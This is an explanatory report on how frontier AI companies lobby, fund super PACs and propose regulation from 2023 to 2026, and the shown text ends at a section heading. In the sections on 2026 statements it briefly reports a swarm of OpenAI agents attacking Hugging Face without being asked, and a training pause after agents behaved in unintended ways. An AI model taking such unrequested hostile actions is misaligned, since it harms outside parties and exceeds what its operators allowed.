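# Frontier AI developers' lobbying, political spending and public calls for regulation

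## The companies, the channels of influence and the records they leave

Frontier AI developers train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Since 2023 the leaders of several developers have asked governments to regulate the technology. Over the same years the companies have hired lobbyists, written to legislators about particular bills and joined associations that lobby for their members. Some companies or their executives have also funded election campaigns. What does a company that says it wants oversight do when a government proposes a particular rule?

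Comparing a company's public calls for regulation with its lobbying is difficult, partly because "regulation" can mean a duty to publish a document or a duty to get permission before building anything. A company that favours the lighter duty may sincerely reject the heavier one. A bill can also have faults that a supporter of its aims would want to fix, so an objection to it does not prove that an earlier call for regulation was insincere. A company that writes a letter supporting a bill may still have tried to change it while legislators were drafting it. How well the comparison can be made depends largely on which records exist, who had to file them, and in whose name.

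### The companies

OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, work almost entirely on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they were concerned that OpenAI had drifted from its original mission of developing AI safely. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on election money, reports that each company is worth close to $1 trillion and that both are moving towards a stock market listing.

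Google makes the Gemini models, Meta runs the Meta AI assistant, Microsoft offers the Copilot assistant, and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, makes Grok. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) compares the privacy policies of US companies that build their own language models and run general-purpose chatbots. It covers these four companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not cover Amazon, which also trains models and rents computing power to other developers on a very large scale. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic.

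Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had large Washington offices before the current wave of AI, and they also lobby on competition law, privacy and taxes. That makes their AI lobbying harder to isolate than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz are also relevant here, though neither is a frontier developer. Nvidia designs the chips on which most developers train their models, and Campaign Legal Center describes it as the world's most valuable company. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, are among the biggest political donors in the field.

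### The rules in dispute

A chief executive who publicly says AI needs regulation could mean licensing, third-party audits or disclosure laws. Licensing is the most demanding kind of rule that companies and legislators have discussed, because a company needs government permission before it trains or releases a model. Third-party audits are less demanding. An outside body checks the developer's safety practices, but the developer may not need anyone's approval to proceed. Disclosure laws are lighter still. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents promptly.

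The debate is also about which government makes the rules. Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Under floor preemption, a federal minimum displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. A moratorium, in this debate, is a fixed period in which states may not make or enforce certain AI laws. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes preemption as a key dispute between the political committees that spent on AI in the 2026 midterm elections. A company that says "We support a single national standard" is calling for regulation if the standard sets substantive requirements, but for less regulation if Congress displaces the state laws and puts little in their place.

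Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Scholars differ on how broadly to define it. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines it as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms", which would include nearly all successful lobbying. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, treats industry participation as an important part of policymaking and reserves the term for cases in which industry co-opts regulation so that private welfare comes before public welfare. On that narrower definition, a rule that matches a company's wishes does not prove capture, since the company may have wanted something that also served the public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), cites the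 political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the same caution.

### The channels and their records

Companies reach governments by several routes, and disclosure law treats each one differently.

| Channel | Record | What a reader can learn | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, testimony, published proposals | Transcripts and company websites | The position a company wants people to know, with a date and a name | Requests that its staff make in private |
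| Comments and letters on rules and bills | Agency dockets, legislative files, released letters | The exact changes a company asked for | Calls and drafts; whether the request had any effect |
| Hired lobbyists | Quarterly federal lobbying report | Total spending, issues, bill numbers, chambers and agencies contacted | Which side the company took; spending per bill |
| Trade associations | The association's own reports and letters | What the association asked for | Which members pushed for it and which disagreed |
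| Super PACs | Filings with the Federal Election Commission | Donors, amounts, candidates helped or opposed | The original source, where the donor is another group |
| 501(c)(4) groups | Annual tax return | The group's political activity | The names of most donors |
| Direct dealings with officials | No single record: contribution reports, press accounts, court papers | Some gifts, and the meetings that someone disclosed | Most conversations |

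Public statements carry the fewest disclosure requirements because they are already public. The U.S. Senate's text of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to certain federal officials, on a client's behalf, about a bill, a rule, an executive order, a contract or another federal policy. The definition excludes speeches and articles, testimony to a congressional committee, and written comments in a public proceeding. A chief executive can therefore call for regulation in testimony to a Senate committee without making a lobbying contact, but asking a senator's aide to change a clause in a bill would count as one.

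Written comments are more specific than speeches. A federal agency that wants to make a rule normally publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and has to consider them before it issues the final text. Most agencies post the comments online, but Tran and colleagues, who collected comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, had to file freedom-of-information requests to obtain 146 of them. In the 2,664 substantive comments they analyzed, businesses cited less evidence than universities, government bodies and civil society groups did in comments of equal length. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through comments alone. Tran and colleagues also report a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments in that study came with no change to the binding text, so comments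 show what a company asked for but are weak evidence that it got it.

Lobbying reports give only an outline of what companies do in private. Federal law requires quarterly reports from organisations that employ lobbyists and spend more than a set amount on lobbying, currently $16,000 a quarter, and from outside lobbying firms for each client that pays them more than $3,500 a quarter. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) tells filers to name the issues, the bills, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on each area. The list does not include whether a company supports or opposes a bill, so two companies could lobby on opposite sides of the same clause and file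 near-identical reports.

The spending figure also has limits. A company that employs lobbyists reports one total each quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000 and not broken down by bill. The total includes fees to outside lobbying firms, so adding those firms' reports to the company's own counts that money twice. It also includes a share of the costs when a chief executive who is not a lobbyist flies to Washington to see an official, though the report need not name the executive. The standard accounting method excludes most lobbying of state governments and advertising that urges citizens to write to Congress. Companies may instead choose a method from the tax code, but they must then leave state lobbying and appeals to the public in the total. A gap between two companies' totals can therefore come partly from their accounting methods. The totals are still useful for following one company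 over time. Bloomberg Law's *Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) reported new highs for both OpenAI and Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, checks a random sample of quarterly lobbying reports each year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 per cent of reports. An estimated 22 per cent of reports may not have properly disclosed the government posts that lobbyists had previously held, which matters to anyone tracing the movement of staff between government and industry. The audit does not look for organisations that failed to register or test whether the reports capture all the lobbying that took place.

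A company that files no lobbying reports may still lobby. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026), which treats public stances, lobbying and campaign donations as separate activities, found no lobbying reports between 2008 and 2025 for 185 of its 836 firms. It infers that those firms spent no more than the thresholds. That is probably right for most of them, but a firm can also be unregistered because nobody who works for it meets the 20 per cent test.

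Member companies fund a trade association, which lobbies in its own name. Legally, the association is the client, and its members are not. A member that files its own reports must include the lobbying share of its dues in its total. The House guidance gives examples of when the association must also name a member. A company that pays $30,000 a month towards an association's lobbying, attends the annual meeting and informally shares a list of its priorities can remain unnamed. But a company that contributes $50,000 to a coalition and whose vice-president helps direct the strategy must appear on the coalition's registration. A company can therefore make large payments without leaving a public record that links it to a particular campaign.

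Election money follows separate rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It makes independent expenditures, such as advertisements for or against a candidate, without coordinating them with any campaign. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, these committees may accept unlimited contributions from individuals and corporations but none from federal contractors. An AI company that holds federal contracts therefore cannot contribute to a super PAC, but its executives can contribute as private individuals.

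Super PACs name their donors, but a 501(c)(4) group, a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, generally does not have to. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025) explains that such a group may lobby without limit and work on election campaigns, so long as campaigning is not its primary activity. The group's public tax return generally does not identify its large donors. If a company gives to a 501(c)(4) group, which then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the group as the donor. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes more generally that donor lists do not necessarily show where the money originated. The public may learn of the company's role only if the company announces it or a reporter finds out.

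Dealings with the executive branch leave the least complete records. Lobbying reports list the agencies that lobbyists contacted. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*, a separate twice-yearly report covers certain political gifts, including those to presidential inaugural committees. Conversations between a president and a chief executive mostly become public through the press or litigation.

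### Company, executive and funded group

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 midterms, and the Los Angeles Times described them in June as "linked to" Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic gave $20 million in company money to one network, while OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million of their own money to the other. The second network also received $100 million with ties to Andreessen Horowitz.

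Press reports can blur the difference between company and personal gifts, in both directions. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs "backed by OpenAI", which suggests a gift from the company. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* names Anthropic as a partial backer of the rival network, Public First, but then says the network is funded by Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei and others. Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million combines company and personal gifts, so it correctly measures money from the industry but cannot be used to determine what any one company gave.

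A company's official position is what it states in its own name, in a letter, a proposal or testimony. An executive's political donation is evidence about the executive. A super PAC's managers choose which candidates to support, so its advertisements and endorsements are the group's own acts. Its donors presumably approve of its general aim but may not approve of every advertisement.

The companies are still not completely separate from the groups. The Los Angeles Times reports that both companies stress their independence, but also that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the network that Brockman funds. Election law does not settle how separate they are, because it defines an expenditure as "independent" when the spender does not coordinate it with a candidate or party, regardless of how closely a super PAC works with its donors.

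People from OpenAI funded both sides of the June 2026 Democratic primary in Manhattan, though the Los Angeles Times lists no gift from OpenAI itself. The network that received Brockman's money spent more than $7.5 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature. The network that received Anthropic's money spent a similar sum to elect him. A third group, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million on his behalf, and its two largest backers were an employee of Anthropic and an employee of OpenAI.

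## Public statements by company leaders, 2023 to 2026

### Licences, tests and a sentence about extinction

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee at the first in a series of hearings on AI oversight. When a senator asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also called for safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself onto other computers, and for audits by independent experts.

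*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes Altman telling the same hearing that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside him, asked for a much lighter approach she called "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself.

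Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the subcommittee in July 2023. He compared near-future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, and said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside bodies and government security experts. He also said that the science of such testing was at an early stage and that Congress should fund it. His proposal would have worked much like a licence, since a model that failed the tests would stay off the market.

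On 30 May, between the two hearings, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all signed it. The statement is good evidence of what they were willing to say about the danger, but it contains no policy proposal, so someone could sign it and favour licensing, voluntary standards or no new law at all.

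Meta's leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, told reporters that June that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said in July that the hype had run ahead of the technology. In October LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. Scepticism about the danger also suited Meta's business, because the company was then letting anyone download its Llama models for free, and a licensing system could have ended that.

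### What senators took from the hearings

Leach studied all six hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Using thematic analysis, Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and looked for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses voiced and senators then repeated. Three such beliefs came up often: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies serve the country's values by building it.

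Altman told senators that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not yet do so. At a later hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without some of Altman's qualifications. Blumenthal also said of the pause in development that some experts had requested, "I don't think it's going to happen."

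The study is better evidence of how people talked than of who persuaded whom. Leach gives representative passages but no counts, so readers cannot tell how common each theme was. A senator who praised American technology may also have believed in it long before the hearing. The claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the industry is too strong. Leach counts ten industry witnesses out of sixteen in one passage, but 21 people testified, and the appendix labels two academics, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as partly industry. Bengio had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

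Leach concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules that slowed development or limited the companies' power. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's main request, because an agency that can withdraw a licence can stop a company. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that included a licensing body.

### The turn to competition with China

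China was already part of the debate in 2023. At Altman's hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, later told the subcommittee that it had to balance security concerns against preserving the American lead. By early 2025, competition with China was central to the largest companies' case to the government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's submission to the White House that March, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote in its own submission that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

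On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". When the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". He also said OpenAI would struggle to comply with fifty different sets of state rules, and that a single "light touch" federal framework would be fine.

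In 2023 Altman asked for a federal agency to decide who could build the most capable systems, but in 2025 he rejected prior government approval. Cruz had worded his question in a way that invited that answer, and Altman may still have favoured a narrow licence for a few very capable models, but he did not defend one. He continued to ask for federal rules of some kind. His answer to Cruz did not rule out safety standards or outside audits, the other two parts of his 2023 proposal, because they could both fit within a light framework.

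The reasoning behind the turn is roughly that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive military and economic advantage, China will keep building whatever the United States does, and safety rules slow American companies down. On this view, the rules themselves endanger national security. Abiri, a legal scholar, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice." He does not dispute that the two countries are rivals, but argues that the reasoning depends on three false assumptions.

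The first assumption is that a lead gained through speed will last. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows development a lot. He points to companies that say clear governance rules streamlined their work, and to research on environmental regulation that found small effects on competitiveness. The third is that going faster without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. Abiri thinks it makes a country less safe, because an unregulated race would also spread tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that neither country could control.

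Abiri's last argument is the strongest, since a country gains little from being first to a technology it cannot control. His evidence on the other two is more open to challenge. A company could reply that if leads last only months, each month matters more, particularly if AI can soon speed up its own development. Research on car emissions and factory pollution may also not apply well to a field whose products change several times a year. And because the article relies on published evidence and does not study the companies from within, it can show that the race argument is weak but not that executives who use it are insincere.

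Some leaders still called for regulation despite fear of China. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican plan to block state AI laws for ten years in a New York Times article. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that he called instead for a federal standard requiring developers to disclose how they test for national security risks and reduce them. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* noted that DeepMind's leader had recently asked for internationally agreed rules. Amodei's article is one of the few statements by a chief executive in these years that opposed a specific measure while Congress was considering it. But the rule he proposed was much lighter than the mandatory tests he had asked for in 2023.

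### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's position hardened quickly in 2026. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he still called transparency legislation "the right place to start". By June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond transparency. His main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks. He now wanted qualified outside bodies to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He again drew a comparison with cars and aeroplanes.

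In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this is a request to prepare for later coordination, not for a slowdown now. Some signatories wanted more; in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said the companies must coordinate to slow the race.

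The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their signatures show that the idea had support among senior leaders at both firms, though they are not company positions. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which linked to the employees' letter and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason was that, since about the summer, AI systems had been contributing much more to building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

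The essay contains a plan with three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

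The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting the evaluators. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not delete a finding because it was unfavourable. Infobae criticises Anthropic for agreeing to let others watch it but not to slow down alone, which is a fair reading of the September text. Amodei wanted an exemption from US antitrust law so that competitors could discuss limits, and he ruled out letting China overtake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he paired the plan with continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He too cited competition with China, in his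 case to argue for joint rules and against slowing alone.

Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The replies, collected in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, are narrower than that. Altman agreed on 12 September that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access. The next day he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said companies need not wait for it or for an antitrust exemption to begin. He did not repeat his 2023 licence proposal in either post, although the outside evaluators resemble the independent auditors he proposed then.

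Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That comes close to rejecting the essay's central request, which covered developing capabilities as well as releasing them. Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path and that the details needed work. He then promoted Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would develop tests and work with federal agencies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the field.

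Critics said that companies had agreed to slow down but had not done so. David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, asked why companies needed government intervention when they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Amodei answered that one company cannot solve the problem by holding back, and that an agreement between competitors may be illegal. But a company can hold back on its own for a time, as OpenAI did that summer when it paused training of its newest model for about two weeks after its agents behaved in unintended ways.

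On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which is more specific about the law he wants. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training or internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and said no incident had caused the delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) judged the proposals more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also quoted Representative Greg Casar, who thinks slowing down is not enough and wants a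 permanent ban on superintelligent systems.

### Did circumstances change?

Amodei says his position shifted because the facts changed. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. In the June essay, he says Anthropic concluded in 2023 and 2024 that disclosure was the right rule for the time because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He says the risks are now clear.

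The dates of Amodei's 2026 statements support his explanation. He called for binding tests a few months after the release of Mythos Preview, and for a slower pace two months after the attack on Hugging Face. His earlier statements fit less well. In July 2023 he had already asked for mandatory tests before release, but by 2025 he was asking for disclosure, a weaker measure. Growing danger cannot explain that change, because models became far more capable in between. Part of the reason may be that testing was immature, as he had acknowledged in 2023. He also gives a political reason in the same June essay, writing that measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible".

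Altman's change is harder to attribute to evidence about risk, since he dropped his licence proposal while his company's models were improving. By May 2025, Chinese developers had nearly caught up on the measures that Abiri cites, and Donald Trump had returned to office and, in January, signed an order against barriers to AI development. OpenAI's submission on China followed in March and Altman's testimony in May. These events were too close together for their timing to show whether Altman was persuaded by Chinese progress or was adjusting to a new government.

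Before either change, Altman's support for regulation in 2023 evidently depended on which rules a government had in mind. A little over a week after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Reuters reported his warning that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI rules, which were much broader than a licence for a few very powerful models. He soon said that the company had no plans to leave.

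Speeches and posts require little of a company, though they can carry some risk. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, and investors may not welcome a promise to slow down. The six-week delay is a more tangible sacrifice, although Amodei describes such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Leaders also seldom name a pending bill. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes one from that September, the federal FRONTIER Act, which critics said would override state laws. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella did not mention it in the posts that The Indian Express collected.

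## Written regulatory proposals published by the companies

Microsoft published an early written proposal, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, in May 2023, nine days after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The company proposed a regulator that would license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. It also called for emergency brakes for AI systems that control infrastructure such as power grids. Microsoft already owned some of the world's largest data centres, so it would probably have found such a licence easier to get than most competitors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main proposals of 2025 and 2026 do not include a licence for models.

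### Comments on the AI Action Plan

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025, and the White House then asked the public what the plan should contain. NITRD, the federal research programme that published the responses, lists 10,068. Tech Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all presented their requests as matters of national security. OpenAI mostly wanted lighter regulation. It asked for federal law to override state AI laws and proposed that developers work with the federal government voluntarily.

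Google also wanted federal preemption. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* quotes its view that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". That passage is about foreign regulation and trade, so it is weaker evidence of what Google would accept from Congress. Meta argued for models that anyone can download. Anthropic asked the government to build its own capacity to test models for security risks. Chips, power and copyright also came up often in the submissions, according to the legal site Just Security.

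Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They found that the industry favoured minimal regulation and seldom argued for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. Frontier labs and internet platforms tended to stress speed and treat regulation as an obstacle, while older suppliers of business technology more often wrote about fairness and accountability.

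The same researchers had a Google language model sort the full set of comments by type of sender and by outlook. In a trial, it agreed with an OpenAI model on about 85 per cent of outlooks, though both could be wrong. A bigger problem for anyone studying lobbying is that the researchers told the model to count every trade association as civil society, whichever industry it represented. In the full count, an association that lobbies for technology companies is therefore in the opposite group from its own members.

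*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments with the finished Action Plan using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals worried most about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing it. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

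That finding covers only the subjects discussed, and a company and its critics can both write about security while wanting opposite policies. It is also weak evidence of influence, because the administration had committed to American leadership and lighter burdens on business before it wrote the plan.

Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract citations from comments on federal AI dockets, and checked the results against about a hundred comments they had annotated by hand. Comments from other organisations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The researchers suggest a division of labour in which companies argue informally and their trade associations cite the law.

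The study is less informative about frontier developers because its 709 business comments come from many kinds of company. It also excludes 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. According to the abstract, universities and government bodies cite significantly more legal sources than businesses do, but neither difference is statistically significant in the main results. The finding on self-citation is more useful for studying particular companies. Over half of all citations to a commenter's own work come from 38 commenters, ten of them businesses.

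### From disclosure to outside testing

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to certify that they follow it. They would also have to publish a system card, a summary of test results and safeguards, with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic argued against rigid government standards because testing methods go out of date within months.

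Anthropic also noted that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted similar frameworks. The law would have changed little about these companies' practices at the time, but it would have stopped them from dropping the frameworks later. Anthropic made the same argument for California's SB 53, a 2025 law with similar requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills through June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, reports that the modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed.

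The two companies published fuller federal plans within about a week of each other in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the state laws and adds government testing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which followed, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI and make testing for these risks mandatory.

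The table compares these plans with Anthropic's 2025 summary and OpenAI's September 2026 call for national rules. Google's and Meta's 2025 submissions do not fit the table's rows because they mostly discuss priorities for government, not duties for developers. "FLOP" stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

| | Anthropic, July 2025 (summary) | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
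|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Largest developers; examples are $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending | Developers of the most capable models; no figure | Developers of models trained with over 10^25 FLOP that also have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | A "handful" of well-resourced labs; no figure |
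| Testing before release | Developer describes its own tests | Developer's own tests, then a government test once the testing body is ready | Developer's own tests, published with the model | Common testing requirements, as in June |
| Third-party audits | None; developer certifies itself | Yearly audit of compliance, plus periodic technical assessments | Independent evaluator regularly reviews the developer's risk report | Independent assessments, as in June |
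| Incident reporting | Not in the summary | Critical incidents involving deployed models; no deadline | Critical incidents, within 15 days | Prompt notice to organisations that a model breaks into; federal reports of other serious incidents |
| Liability | Not in the summary | No "blanket" protection from liability | Compliance gives no protection from liability | Not addressed |
| Penalties | False statements illegal; no amounts | "Enforceable consequences"; no amounts | Fines that rise with repeated violations and global revenue; no amounts | None specified |
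| Enforcing body | Not named | Not named; the testing body cannot block a release | A government agency, not named | Not named |
| Effect on state law | None specified; states could adopt the framework | Displaces state laws on the same frontier risks | Displaces state law only if the federal regime meets or exceeds the framework's own strongest measures, and only on the functions Congress chooses to cover | States should act until Congress does |

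Anthropic's revenue threshold rose fivefold between its two plans, though the first figure was only an example. The later plan places heavier duties on companies but probably covers fewer of them. OpenAI also wants to exempt start-ups and small developers but gives no figures, so a legislator could not tell from its plan which companies the law would cover.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI on enforcement, but its proposals are less strict than Amodei's comparison with aeroplanes suggests. A new type of aircraft needs approval before it can carry passengers. Anthropic's framework offers a range of ways to "block or deter" dangerous models, and says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. In the main option, an agency would act if a developer had skipped a required report, or if a risk assessment had found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The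 agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Most of this would happen after a release. One of the suggested safeguards against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a risk, so if it thought a model was dangerous but the developer and the evaluator did not, it would have to let the release go ahead. Amodei's November proposals are stricter and also cover training and internal use.

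### What two clauses would change

OpenAI's main clause on testing would give a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. Frontier developers already voluntarily let CAISI test some models before release. Under the clause, OpenAI would be legally required to submit a powerful new model, wait until CAISI finished testing or a legal deadline passed, and publish the findings along with its response. The wait and the publication would be new steps.

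OpenAI would still decide whether to release the model, even if it had not made changes that CAISI recommended. If CAISI missed the deadline, OpenAI could release the model without penalty. The clause would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, and the blueprint sets no date for that.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique with the same title as OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the plan's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. It also notes that OpenAI leaves "severe risk" undefined. The think tank argues that, because of the deadline, the test would have force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. That is a serious weakness, since a Congress that disliked the rule could leave it in place and cut CAISI's budget. OpenAI does ask for permanent legal status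 and funding for CAISI, which would reduce this danger if Congress agreed.

Anthropic's proposed clause on independent evaluation would take effect within six months of the law's passage. Anthropic already publishes its safety policy and submits models to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. The clause would also require it to give an unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models to an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator could publish its disagreements with Anthropic's conclusions and say whether the redactions in the public version were justified. Anthropic does not have to accept such public review under CAISI's existing tests.

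Anthropic promised something similar in September when it agreed to admit outside evaluators, so the clause would mainly prevent it from reversing that commitment. A competitor that admits no evaluators would have to do much more to comply.

The objection about missing methods applies here too. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and six months is a short time to create one. It also warns that developers may shop around for a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, but the framework makes this optional.

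### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

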